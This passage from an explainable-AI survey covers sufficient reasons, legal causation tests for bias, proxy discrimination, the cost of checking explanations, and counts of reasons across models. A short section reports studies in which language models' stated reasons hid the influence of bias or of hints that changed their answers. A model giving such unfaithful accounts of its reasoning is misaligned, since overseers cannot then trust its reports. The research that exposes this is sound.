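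Since 1991, Title VII has also offered an easier route. An employee can win by showing that a protected trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. If the employer shows that it would have made the same decision without considering the trait, the court can still declare the practice unlawful, issue some injunctions and award legal costs. It cannot award damages or order the employer to hire anyone.

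It is less clear how to apply this standard to a formula. *Intolerable Asymmetry & Uncertainty* (2021) notes that "motivating factor" is seldom defined, except as less demanding than but-for causation. Sullivan writes in *Making Too Much of Too Little?* that even a "smidgeon" of bias seems to be enough in theory, but that the rule has had little effect in practice. One plausible translation is the NESS test, which a characteristic passes if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason.

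The table applies these tests to C3's decisions to illustrate their logic. It is not legal advice. We assume that an employer uses C3 to choose whom to hire and that the law protects hometown as it protects sex. We ignore the employer's intent, which courts consider but a formula does not contain. The table includes Nancy, who would have something to sue over, because Bob, Scott and Lisa were all accepted.

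| Applicant | Is the decision biased? | Strict "because" statement naming a protected feature? | Protected features that pass the but-for test | Protected features that pass as a "motivating factor", read as NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | yes | no | none | sex, hometown |
| Scott | yes | yes | sex | sex |
| Lisa | no | no | none | hometown |
| Nancy | yes | yes | sex, hometown | sex, hometown |

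The but-for test does no better than the strict rule in Bob's case. Either his sex or his hometown is enough to get him in, so changing one at a time doesn't change the decision and the test identifies neither, although no one with his grades and exam result gets in without at least one of them. The "motivating factor" standard identifies both features, but it also identifies Lisa's hometown, which made no difference to her outcome.

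The limit on remedies in Title VII distinguishes Lisa's case from Bob's only if we read it as removing both of Bob's features at once. Lisa's employer could show that it would have accepted her whatever her hometown. Bob's employer could show the same about his sex and his hometown separately, but not about both together. The statute refers to "the impermissible motivating factor" in the singular, which does not settle whether to remove one feature or both.

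The difficulty would be greater if different statutes protected Bob's two features. *Cross Statute Employment Discrimination Claims and the Need for a Super Statute* (2022) discusses employees whose claims combine traits protected by different statutes. The remedies can depend on whether a court treats such a claim as, for example, "national origin-plus" under Title VII or "age-plus" under the age statute. Even an employee who claims only race discrimination faces two standards of causation when suing under both Title VII and an older civil rights statute.

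Legal scholars have criticized the but-for test for missing discrimination. In *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, Krishnamurthi imagines an employer who fires everyone who is bisexual or pansexual, including Xander, a bisexual man. If we change only Xander's sex, we get a bisexual woman, whom the employer would also have fired, so his sex is not a but-for cause. Unlike Bob's sex, which occurs in one of Bob's sufficient reasons, Xander's sex occurs in none of his. So if sex is the only protected feature, Darwiche and Hirth's definition misses the case too.

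Krishnamurthi also doubts that the Court in *Bostock* changed only one thing. The Court compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would presumably have kept. But these two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. Comparing the man with a gay woman keeps orientation fixed, and the employer would probably have fired her too. So before anyone can apply the test of changing one thing at a time, they have to decide what counts as one thing.

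Bavli (2021), in *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation*, considers both the but-for and motivating-factor tests inadequate and proposes amending the statutes to adopt a standard based on NESS. For C3, such a standard would cover Bob's case, but it would presumably also need a way to handle Lisa's.

### When another feature stands in for a protected one

A classifier can also disadvantage a group without using any protected feature. Suppose the college removes M and R from C3 and instead admits applicants with high grades if they passed the exam or rowed for a men's club. A rower with high grades who failed the exam gets in because of his grades and his rowing. This "because" statement is true and names no protected feature, and the decision is unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition, even though no woman can get in this way.

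In *proxy discrimination*, an apparently neutral feature stands in for a protected one. Title VII addresses part of the problem with a separate rule on *disparate impact*, which can make a practice unlawful if it affects protected groups unequally and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) instead use sufficient reasons to try to identify proxy discrimination in a single decision.

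They add *background knowledge*, a set of constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature q is a *proxy* for a protected feature p if, in some context, we can infer the value of p from learning that q has a certain value. The context must not mention p or q, must not determine p without q, and must fit at least one real person. In the rowing example, having rowed for a men's club is a proxy for being male in every context. Other features may be proxies only in combination with certain facts.

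Sonna and Grastien show that proxies cause trouble for Darwiche and Hirth's original definition of bias. If a real person's value of q reveals p, then someone identical except for the opposite value of p, such as a woman who rowed for a men's club, cannot exist according to the background knowledge. An unbiased classifier becomes biased if we reverse its decision on her alone, because it then treats two inputs differently that differ only in a protected feature. The definition can therefore count one classifier as biased and another as unbiased even though both make the same decision about every real person.

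Under their own, broader definition, a sufficient reason is biased if it contains the protected feature, or if all the real people it applies to have the same value of that feature. A decision is biased, given the background knowledge, if all its sufficient reasons are biased. By this definition, the rower's admission is biased.

For their case study, Sonna and Grastien simplified a dataset of German loan applicants to ten binary features, trained a single-layer neural network to sort applicants into good and bad credit risks, and treated gender as the protected feature. The data contained no single women who wanted to borrow for a car, and Sonna and Grastien used this fact as the background knowledge. Among applicants borrowing for a car, being single is therefore a proxy for being male.

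The network rated Yahya, a man, a good risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, his being single and his borrowing for a car. It does not include gender, so changing his gender alone would not have changed the rating. But under the constraint, only men are both single and borrowing for a car, so Sonna and Grastien classify the decision as biased and say that Yahya got his rating primarily due to his gender.

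That conclusion goes further than the example supports. The paper gives one explanation for Yahya, but its definition requires every explanation to be biased, and he may have others that apply to women too. The constraint is also doubtful, because single women do borrow money for cars, even if none appear in the dataset. The paper's other worked example, Hawa, is a single woman borrowing for a car. The constraint implies that she cannot exist, but she has every characteristic in Yahya's explanation, and the network rates her a good risk as well.

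Sonna and Grastien argue that Yahya's rating is nonetheless fair. They look for a counterpart explanation that represents the same underlying aptitude in a woman, and propose a woman who is not single but has the same age group, savings and credit duration. The network rates her a good risk too. They conclude that treating two groups fairly may sometimes require an explanation to include a protected feature or a proxy for one, because the same aptitude can show up differently in each group.

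This verdict depends on treating a single man borrowing for a car as equivalent to a woman who is not single. Sonna and Grastien assume such a mapping between groups is available, and their method does not show that it is the right one. They present the study as a proof of concept and do not report how many of the network's decisions are biased or unfair by their definitions.

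## How can one check that a decision has only one sufficient reason?

The obvious way to check a "because" statement is to list all the sufficient reasons for the decision and count them. The list can be very long, but a test with two steps makes it unnecessary:

1. Change each feature of the instance alone, run the classifier each time, and collect the characteristics whose change reverses the decision.
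2. Check whether the collected characteristics together guarantee the decision.

If they do, they are the only sufficient reason, and the classifier decided "because" of them. Otherwise, no strict "because" statement about the decision is true.

The first step collects exactly the necessary characteristics. As shown earlier, changing only a necessary characteristic reverses the decision. Conversely, if a characteristic is not necessary, some sufficient reason leaves it out. That reason still holds when only that characteristic changes, so the decision stays the same.

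The second step works because a decision has a single sufficient reason exactly when its necessary characteristics together guarantee it, as shown earlier.

The table gives the first step for Susan and Greg.

| Changed feature | Susan {E, F, G, ¬W} | Greg {E, ¬F, ¬G, W} |
|---|---|---|
| E, entrance exam | rejected | rejected |
| F, first application | admitted | admitted |
| G, high grades | rejected | admitted |
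| W, work experience | admitted | admitted |

For Susan we collect E and G. Her admission passes the test because C1 admits everyone who passed the exam and has high grades. For Greg we collect only E. The test fails because E does not guarantee admission, since C1 rejects a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has low grades and no work experience.

Four runs of C1 are enough to show that Greg's admission has several sufficient reasons. C1 admits Greg as he is, and still admits him if we make him a first-time applicant or remove his work experience, but rejects him if we do both. In general, if several changes reverse a decision together but none reverses it alone, they include a contrastive explanation with more than one feature, so the decision has more than one sufficient reason.

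If a feature has more than two values, we try every other value and collect the characteristic if at least one reverses the decision. If we collect nothing, as when three examiners all vote to pass a thesis that needs two votes, the decision fails the test unless the classifier always makes the same decision.

### Starting from one sufficient reason

Most explanation programs return one sufficient reason, which they find by removing unnecessary characteristics from the instance one at a time. An instance with 20 characteristics has more than a million subsets, but this method needs only 20 checks.

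Finding one sufficient reason never shows that there are no others. For Greg, the program returns {E, W} or {E, ¬F}, depending on the order of removal, and the output doesn't indicate that a second reason exists. Running the program again with several different orders may not reveal the second reason either, because every order that tries removing ¬F before W gives {E, W}.

To check whether a sufficient reason is the only one, we change each of its characteristics while keeping all the others fixed. If every change reverses the decision, all the characteristics in the reason are necessary, so it is the only one. Changing W does not reverse Greg's admission, so there must be another sufficient reason without W.

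This variant is convenient for someone who already has a sufficient reason or wants to check someone else's "because" statement. For someone who has neither, it is slower than the two-step test, because the program must check a guarantee for every feature, while the two-step test needs only one such check.

The program would run faster if it dropped, all at once, every characteristic that it could drop alone. This shortcut is safe for exactly those decisions that have a single sufficient reason, because the characteristics it keeps are the necessary ones. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) warns that the shortcut is unsound in general, since two features may each be irrelevant alone but critical together, as Greg's earlier application and work experience are. The second step of the test checks whether the shortcut works.

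### The cost of the second step

For a classifier with n two-valued features, the first step takes n runs in addition to the original one. The second step covers every input that has the collected characteristics. If 30 two-valued features remain free, there are more than a billion such inputs. For some types of model, this step can be done without trying them all.

| Model | How to check that a property guarantees a decision | Worst-case difficulty |
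|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Follow every path that is consistent with the property and compare the answers at the ends | polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier | Set all free features to their lowest values, then to their highest, and compare the two answers | polynomial |
| Naive Bayes classifier | Give each free feature the value that counts most against the decision | polynomial |
| d-DNNF circuit | Fix the property's values and compute whether the other answer is still possible | polynomial |
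| Random forest | Have a solver search for a counterexample | coNP-complete |
| Neural network | Have a verification program search for a counterexample | coNP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A d-DNNF circuit is a formula drawn as a network of "and" and "or" gates. Such questions are easy to answer for these circuits because the inputs to an "and" gate share no features and no two inputs to an "or" gate are ever true together. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) bases a query language for explanations on this kind of check, and its results apply to any type of model for which the check takes polynomial time.

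A classifier is monotonic if raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. C1 is monotonic if we reverse F to mean "has applied before". To check whether E guarantees admission, we then need to test only the applicant who passed the exam and has the least favourable value for every other feature. C1 rejects this applicant, so E does not guarantee admission.

A random forest is harder to check because its trees vote. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, prove that deciding whether a property guarantees a forest's decision is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, every "no" has a short proof that is easy to check. Here, the proof is a single input that has the property but gets the other decision. A "yes" may have no short proof, and no known method is fast in every case. In practice, one translates the question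 into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. For a positive decision, the formula describes an input that has the property but that most of the trees vote against. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property guarantees the decision.

The solver is sometimes unnecessary. If the necessary characteristics guarantee the votes of more than half the trees, they also guarantee the forest's decision. Testing each tree separately takes only time proportional to the size of the forest. But this test can fail even when the characteristics do guarantee the decision, because different trees may make up the majority for different inputs.

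Audemard and colleagues use the same idea to define *majoritary reasons*, which are sets of features that guarantee the votes of a majority of trees, but no longer do so if any one feature is removed. These are quick to find but can contain superfluous features. In a forest of three trees, the decision about an orchid with all four features has the sufficient reasons {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}, but the majoritary reasons {x1, x2, x4}, {x1, x3, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. We therefore can't determine the number of sufficient reasons by counting majoritary reasons.

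In the worst case, a strict "because" statement about a forest is easier to check than the weaker claim that a property is *a* sufficient reason. Checking the weaker claim is DP-complete, meaning it combines a coNP question with one from NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof. One must show that the property guarantees the decision and that no smaller part of it does. The second step can require a search, because the input that shows a characteristic is needed may differ from the instance in many features. For a "because" statement with two-valued features, that input is always the instance with only that characteristic changed, so a single run of the forest on it replaces the search.

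The test is also easier because it requires only the necessary features, those that occur in every sufficient reason. Huang and colleagues prove that for monotonic classifiers and d-DNNF circuits, deciding whether a feature occurs in at least one sufficient reason is NP-hard, although deciding whether it is necessary takes polynomial time.

### Computing the complete reason with a circuit

Someone who wants to check many decisions by the same classifier can convert it into a circuit once and reuse it. Darwiche and Hirth start from a *Decision-DNNF circuit*. It contains only "and" gates, "or" gates, characteristics and the constants true and false. The inputs to an "and" gate share no features, and every "or" gate makes a decision on one feature X, with the form

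(X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν)

where μ is what remains to be satisfied if X is true, and ν what remains if X is false. C1 can take this form:

C1 = E ∧ [(F ∧ μ) ∨ (¬F ∧ true)], with μ = (G ∧ true) ∨ (¬G ∧ W)

Two operations turn the circuit into the complete reason for a decision. The first, *consensus*, adds a third input, μ ∧ ν, to every "or" gate. This does not change which applicants C1 admits, since anyone who satisfies both μ and ν gets through whatever her value of X is. For C1 it gives

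E ∧ [(F ∧ μ) ∨ ¬F ∨ μ], with μ = G ∨ (¬G ∧ W) ∨ W

The second operation, *filtering*, replaces every characteristic that the instance lacks with "false". Greg lacks F and G, so filtering reduces μ to W and the whole circuit to E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), which is his complete reason.

Filtering without consensus would have given E ∧ ¬F, making it look as if C1 admitted Greg because he passed the exam and had applied before. The original circuit considers work experience only for first-time applicants, so filtering out F also removes W. Applying consensus before filtering avoids this by recording that work experience is enough for both first-time and repeat applicants.

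For a rejection, one applies the same operations to a circuit for ¬C1. Both operations take time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if the decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth call the result a *reason circuit*. It is easy to work with because no feature occurs in it both as a characteristic and as its opposite, so making a characteristic true can never turn the circuit from true to false. To check the statement "because τ", we need to show two things:

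- τ guarantees the complete reason. We set the characteristics in τ to true and all others to false, and evaluate the circuit. If it is true even then, it is true for every input with τ.
- The complete reason implies each characteristic in τ. We set that characteristic to false and all others to true. If the circuit is false even then, nothing can satisfy it without that characteristic.

To check the statement "because he passed the exam and had applied before", we first set E (he passed the exam) and ¬F (he had applied before) to true and W to false. Greg's circuit is true, so the two facts were enough. Next, we set only E to false, leaving the rest true, including W. The circuit becomes false, so he needed the exam. But if we set only ¬F to false, the circuit stays true because W is true. He therefore didn't need to have applied before, so the statement is false.

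This takes one evaluation for τ as a whole and one for each of its characteristics. Each evaluation goes through the circuit once, so the total time is proportional to the size of the circuit times the number of characteristics in τ. If nobody has proposed a property, we can test every characteristic of the instance in the same way, collect the necessary ones, and check whether they guarantee the complete reason.

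Building the original circuit is the slow step. In the worst case, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the model, and then a method that takes time proportional to the circuit's size doesn't help.

### Lists that leave out a reason

Some programs list sufficient reasons from a *prime implicant cover*, a set of prime implicants that is enough to express the classifier's formula but may omit other prime implicants. The resulting list may therefore be incomplete, which can mislead someone checking a "because" statement or an auditor looking for bias.

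In the earlier example, with the formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and the input X, Y, Z, the program may find {X, Z} and miss {X, Y}. Someone who counted only one result would conclude that the classifier answered yes because of X and Z. But that conclusion is false, because Z is not necessary: the answer is still yes if only Z changes.

Darwiche and Hirth point out that the 2018 algorithm of Shih and colleagues is incomplete because it relies on covers, so the 30 sufficient reasons it found for one Republican may not be all of them. Two reasons on such a list rule out a "because" statement, but a list with only one reason does not establish it. One still has to check the effect of changing each characteristic in that reason.

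### How large a model can exact methods handle?

In 2026, exact methods work for many models that use tables of data, but not for large neural networks.

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) converts random forests into circuits with a *sorting network*, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts its inputs in order. If the inputs are the trees' yes-or-no votes, the middle output shows whether at least half the trees voted yes. The method handled forests of 1,000 trees with a depth of at most four. The largest circuits had about 3.8 million nodes in total and took 324 seconds to build. However, these circuits do not have the form needed to compute complete reasons quickly.

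Circuits that do have that form take much more computation to build. Ji and Darwiche built them for 19 datasets with between 4 and 34 features, using forests of 9 to 100 trees. The average time to build the circuit for one class ranged from half a second to 53 minutes across datasets. They note that solver-based methods can handle more trees, though these methods normally look for one explanation at a time. This doesn't limit the two-step test, which calls the solver only once.

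Zhang and Darwiche tested their method on 554 Bayesian network classifier problems with up to 30 features, with a limit of four hours each. It completed 492, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. One problem had 22 two-valued features and therefore 4,194,304 possible inputs, but the circuit their method built had only 2,453 nodes. Building it took 30 seconds, while the earlier method had needed almost seven hours.

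Neural networks are much harder to check. Exact methods usually consider only small changes to the input, so a property "guarantees the decision" if the decision stays the same as long as no free pixel changes by more than a set amount. A property can pass this weaker test without guaranteeing the decision for all images.

Even the weaker test quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measure a network's size by its activations, the units that make its output non-linear. For networks with 20 or 100 activations, their method found explanations up to 16 times faster than earlier methods. They also tried a network with 230,000 activations on three small colour photographs, allowing changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels and 60 seconds for each check. The standard method took about seven hours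 per image and kept 731 features on average. It kept all of them because the checks ran out of time, not because it had found counterexamples showing that the features were needed.

De Palma and colleagues propose reporting such features separately as "unknown". With this change, the program took under two hours per image. It found counterexamples for 467 features on average and left 266 unknown. Some of the unknown features may be superfluous, so the result may not be a sufficient reason, let alone the only one.

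Approximate methods can handle deeper networks. Boumazouza and colleagues replace the network with simple upper and lower bounds on its output. If the bounds show that a property guarantees the decision, the guarantee holds for all permitted changes, but the bounds can be too loose to show a guarantee that exists. In the two-step test, they can therefore confirm a "because" statement but cannot refute one. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, their method returned explanations of 322 features on average in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for an earlier exact method. It also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper network that they say is beyond methods that use only exact verification.

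A model designed to be simple can make the problem easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so a program can examine the features one at a time. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this to find a smallest explanation with a logarithmic rather than exponential number of checks. The paper acknowledges that the checks themselves do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

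Refuting a "because" statement about a large network can still be easy. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, and it reads one image as a 7. Trying every other shade for every pixel, one pixel at a time, takes 199,920 runs. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes. If none of the runs changes the answer, no pixel is necessary. Fixing no pixels does not guarantee a 7 either, since the network does not call every image a 7, so no strict "because" statement in terms of pixels is true.

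### What sampling can and cannot show

With a large language model, or a model that one can use only through a website, there is no formula to analyse. One can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. A single well-chosen input can refute the statement "because τ" in either of two ways:

- It has τ but gets a different decision, so τ was not enough.
- It differs from the instance in one characteristic of τ but gets the same decision, so that characteristic was not necessary.

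(The second assumes two-valued features. With more values, one has to try them all.)

Sampling cannot prove that τ was sufficient unless the sample includes every input with τ. Suppose we draw 10,000 random inputs with τ and they all get the same decision. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs are exceptions. If 30 binary features are free to vary, there could still be more than 300,000 exceptions, and a single one would mean that τ was not sufficient. The estimate also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

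Popular tools such as LIME and Anchor use samples to explain models, and Ji and Darwiche stress that these explanations come with no formal guarantee. Anchor looks for a property that nearly always leads to the same decision. Darwiche and Hirth describe its results as approximations of sufficient reasons. A result is "optimistic" if it leaves out part of a sufficient reason, and so does not guarantee the decision, and "pessimistic" if it contains a whole sufficient reason plus something unnecessary.

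### Testing what a model says about its own decision

A language model can state its own reasons for a decision. Suppose a university uses one to assess applications, and it writes about Greg, "I admitted him because he passed the exam and has work experience". The model generates this sentence in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that it is true of the decision. We can test it as we would anyone else's explanation, by editing the application and running the model again. If the model also admits Greg without work experience, the statement is false in the strict sense. If it rejects another applicant who passed the exam and has work experience, those two facts were not sufficient for admission.

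Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a tester has to either turn off the randomness or repeat each run and compare how often each answer occurs. The tester also has to decide which facts in the text count as features.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) had a second language model change one concept in each question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom. They then compared the concepts that affected the first model's answers with those cited in its explanations. In a task about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of the bias, and in a medical task, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

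Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Unless the switch was due to chance, removing the hint changes the answer back, so the hint is a necessary characteristic and every true "because" statement has to mention it. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

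Changing one thing at a time, as in these studies, is the first step of the two-step test. It can show that an explanation omits something necessary, but not whether the cited facts were enough. It also can't distinguish a fact that played no part from one that had a backup. C1's decision stays the same whether we change Greg's low grades or remove his work experience, although work experience belongs to a sufficient reason and low grades do not. The difference appears only if we first make him a first-time applicant. Removing his work experience then changes the decision to a rejection, while changing his low grades still has no effect.

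## How often do decisions have only one sufficient reason?

Eleven of C1's sixteen possible decisions have only one sufficient reason. C1 admits seven applicants, and three of these admissions have a single reason because the applicant has exactly one of the alternatives in C1's bracket (an earlier application, high grades or work experience). Eight of the nine rejections also have a single reason. The other has two, because the applicant fails the exam and has none of the alternatives. But C1 is a made-up example with only four features. For classifiers trained on data, the published counts range from one sufficient reason per decision to many trillions.

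### Decision trees grown without limits

In an early large count, Audemard and colleagues (2021) trained ten decision trees on each of 90 standard datasets, holding back a different tenth of the data for testing each time. For up to 100 test cases per tree, they ran a program that counts the sufficient reasons exactly without listing them, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The program finished every case in time on 87 of the datasets.

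The paper reports results for 12 datasets, chosen from those with many instances or many features. For three of these, the program timed out too often to give a median. The table shows eight of the other nine. The node counts are averages over the ten trees, and the features are binary.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Necessary features (median) | Relevant features (median) | Sufficient reasons (median) | Sufficient reasons (maximum) |
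|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 1,230 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 444 |
| contraceptive | 1,252 | 8 | 25 | 20.5 | 4,272 |
| farm-ads | 545 | 16 | 73 | 1,177.5 | 922 million |
| recidivism | 13,829 | 6 | 60 | 10,387 | 9.7 million |
| spambase | 536 | 9 | 68 | 15,712 | 2.5 billion |
| christine | 853 | 8 | 92 | 63,108 | 2.2 trillion |
| mnist49 | 540 | 9 | 91 | 7.4 million | 716 trillion |
| mnist38 | 507 | 8 | 93.5 | 14.8 million | 17 trillion |

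The lowest median is 16, for compas, a dataset about criminal defendants. The highest is about 459 trillion, for a loan dataset that isn't in the table. Audemard and colleagues also show an image of a handwritten digit whose classification has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, and give two that differ in many pixels.

We cannot determine the share of decisions with exactly one sufficient reason from medians and maxima. The median of 16 for compas means that at least half of its decisions had 16 or more sufficient reasons, so the share with exactly one could be anything from zero to nearly half. The same is true of the other datasets.

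Audemard and colleagues had the data to work out what share of decisions have only one sufficient reason, because they computed the necessary and relevant features for every decision. A decision has a single sufficient reason exactly when all its relevant features are necessary. If there is only one reason, it contains every relevant feature, so all of them are necessary. Conversely, if every relevant feature is necessary, each sufficient reason consists of all the relevant features, so there can be only one.

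The trees are also larger than they need to be. The training program did not limit their depth or prune them afterwards. The recidivism trees have almost 14,000 nodes on average, yet they classify only 63% of the test cases correctly.

### How the number gets so large

Audemard and colleagues attribute the enormous counts to features that are relevant but not necessary. Such a feature is in some sufficient reasons but not in others, so something else can take its place. Greg's admission has two of these features, his earlier application and his work experience, and either can replace the other, so it has two sufficient reasons. If a decision required one feature from each of ten separate pairs like this, only 20 features would be relevant but not necessary, but there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons. With 40 pairs, there would be more than a trillion.

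In the table, the typical gap is 13 features for compas and more than 80 for the handwritten digits. Tree size is a much worse guide to the number of reasons. The recidivism trees have 27 times as many nodes as the mnist38 trees, but their median number of reasons is over a thousand times smaller.

Even a shallow tree can give a decision a huge number of reasons. Audemard and colleagues prove this with a tree in which all paths are equally long, every test uses a different feature, and each test at the bottom leads to one "yes" and one "no". Let s(d) be the number of sufficient reasons when the tree has depth d. With a single test, s(1) = 1. In a tree that is one level deeper, some sufficient reasons include the result of the top test. Each of these also needs a sufficient reason from the branch that the instance follows, so there are s(d) of them. The others leave out the top test, so they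 have to guarantee the answer in both branches, and there are s(d) × s(d) ways to do that. Together this gives

s(d + 1) = s(d)² + s(d)

and the numbers are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A tree of depth six has 63 features, and a single decision by it can have more than three million sufficient reasons. For n features the depth is only log₂(n + 1), while the number of reasons is at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2), rounded down.

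The paper states this theorem for every instance, which is too strong. The argument works only if all the bottom tests would give the same answer for the instance. For example, the earlier formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) is a depth-two tree of this type with Z as the top test. The input X, Y, Z has two sufficient reasons, {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but the input X, ¬Y, Z has only {X, Z}. The theorem is true of some instances, which is enough to show that the number of sufficient reasons can be exponential.

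A decision by this tree has only one sufficient reason when, at every test above the bottom one, the branch not taken would have given the other answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of this is one half at each such test, so 1/2^(d−1) of the decisions made by a tree of depth d have one sufficient reason. That is half of them at depth two and 1 in 32 at depth six. Trees trained on data are less regular, and real inputs are not equally likely, so these figures are not estimates for real classifiers.

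### Smaller trees

Darwiche and Ji (2022) counted the sufficient reasons for decisions by pruned trees, including trees for three of the same datasets. The tree for compas had 55 nodes and an average of 1.7 sufficient reasons per decision. The tree for adult, a dataset about people's incomes, had 726 nodes and an average of 2.8. The tree for spambase had 189 nodes and an average of 35.8.

If decisions have fewer than 2 sufficient reasons on average, some of them must have exactly one. Every decision has at least one, and each decision with several adds at least one more to the total, so the share with several is at most the average minus 1. For the pruned compas tree, that limit is 70%, so at least about 30% of its decisions had exactly one sufficient reason.

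The contrast with the unpruned trees has two possible causes. The pruned trees are smaller, and Darwiche and Ji treat a numeric feature such as age as one feature with several intervals, while Audemard and colleagues make each threshold a separate yes-or-no feature. Neither study varies one of these while keeping the other fixed.

Pruning does not always keep the number of sufficient reasons low. For gisette, another set of handwritten digits, the pruned tree had only 231 nodes, but its decisions had an average of 3,288 each. This average leaves out 486 of the 1,000 decisions, for which a program could not finish listing the reasons within a minute, so the true average is probably higher.

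In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) limited their trees to a depth of six. On 20 datasets, with 100 test cases each, their program listed all the sufficient reasons for every decision within 100 seconds. They do not report how many reasons it found.

### Random forests and other models

The most useful recent counts are in the 2026 paper by Ji and Darwiche, who listed all the sufficient reasons for up to 100 decisions by each of 19 random forests. The trees in these forests have a maximum depth of four. The table shows the results for nine of the forests.

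| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Average number of sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 1.00 |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,996 | 1.09 |
| new-thyroid | 5 | 100 | 1,298 | 1.59 |
| ecoli | 7 | 50 | 1,310 | 2.08 |
| magic | 10 | 32 | 968 | 5.97 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 403 | 40.33 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 615 | 132.04 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,092 | 3.50 |
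| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 761.00 |

Ji and Darwiche do not report the share of decisions with exactly one sufficient reason either, but for three forests we can infer a minimum from the average number of reasons. All 22 test decisions about iris flowers must have had a single sufficient reason, since even one exception would have raised the average to 1.05. The share is at least about 90% for banknote, which separates genuine banknotes from forged ones, and at least about 40% for new-thyroid. The other 16 averages are above 2, and an average that high does not imply a minimum on its own, because a few decisions with very many reasons could account for it.

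The sufficient reasons for the iris decisions are also short. A decision with one sufficient reason has one contrastive explanation for each characteristic in that reason. These decisions had 1.59 contrastive explanations on average, so the typical "because" statement about an iris would include one or two measurements.

The same paper reports the *robustness* of each decision, the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it. If the robustness is 2 or more, no single change reverses the decision, so it has no necessary characteristic and a "because" statement is ruled out. The average was above 1 for 16 of the 19 forests, so each of them made at least one such decision. For ecoli the average was exactly 1, so every decision had a necessary characteristic, as Greg's admission does. But ecoli decisions had 2.08 reasons on average, so some must have had several sufficient reasons.

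The available counts for Bayesian network classifiers date from 2022, when Darwiche and Ji tested five of them, with between 22 and 46 features, on 1,000 random inputs each. The averages ranged from 9.6 to 145.4 sufficient reasons per decision. Zhang and Darwiche's 2026 experiments use three of the same networks, but they measure the circuits' size and construction time, not the number of reasons.

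There is even less evidence about models that classify images. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) counts explanations made of concepts instead of pixels. Three search methods found averages of 42.5, 216.2 and 547.7 explanations per image for one model's recognition of cars, using one way of erasing concepts. Each search had a limited budget, so these averages partly depend on how far it got. They also don't count sufficient reasons over the model's inputs.

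### What makes a single reason more or less likely?

The clearest pattern in the random forest results is that decisions tend to have more sufficient reasons when the forest has more features. The 12 forests with ten features or fewer all average fewer than seven sufficient reasons per decision. Of the seven with 13 or more, all but ann-thyroid average over 28. More trees or nodes do not seem to matter in the same way, since the ionosphere forest is the smallest of the 19 and has the highest average. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the forests with many features mostly have fewer trees.

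Part of the explanation is that no sufficient reason contains another, which limits how many a decision can have for a given number of features. The limit is six with four features and over two billion with 34.

The other influences below are inferences from how sufficient reasons work. None of these studies measures them separately.

A longer path through a decision tree has more tests, and at each one the branch not taken might have led to the same decision. Where it would have, the instance may have another sufficient reason that leaves out that test. Limiting the tree's depth or pruning it should therefore make decisions with only one sufficient reason more common.

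If two features carry much the same information, a classifier that uses both can often reach its decision from either. Random forests should be especially prone to this, because some trees may rely on one feature and some on the other. Darwiche and Ji found random inputs to their decision trees much easier to analyse than real ones. Real inputs may have more sufficient reasons because their features tend to support the same decision, but Darwiche and Ji do not report the counts for random inputs.

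The number of sufficient reasons can depend on how thresholds are encoded. Suppose a lender approves everyone over 40, and also everyone over 30 who has a job, and an employed 45-year-old applies. If "over 30" and "over 40" are separate features, the approval has two sufficient reasons, {over 40} and {over 30, employed}. If age is a single feature with three intervals, the only sufficient reason is that the applicant is over 40. Decision trees can create many such threshold features. The adult dataset has 13 original features in Darwiche and Ji's version, but the unpruned trees of Audemard and colleagues use almost 3,000 binary features on average.

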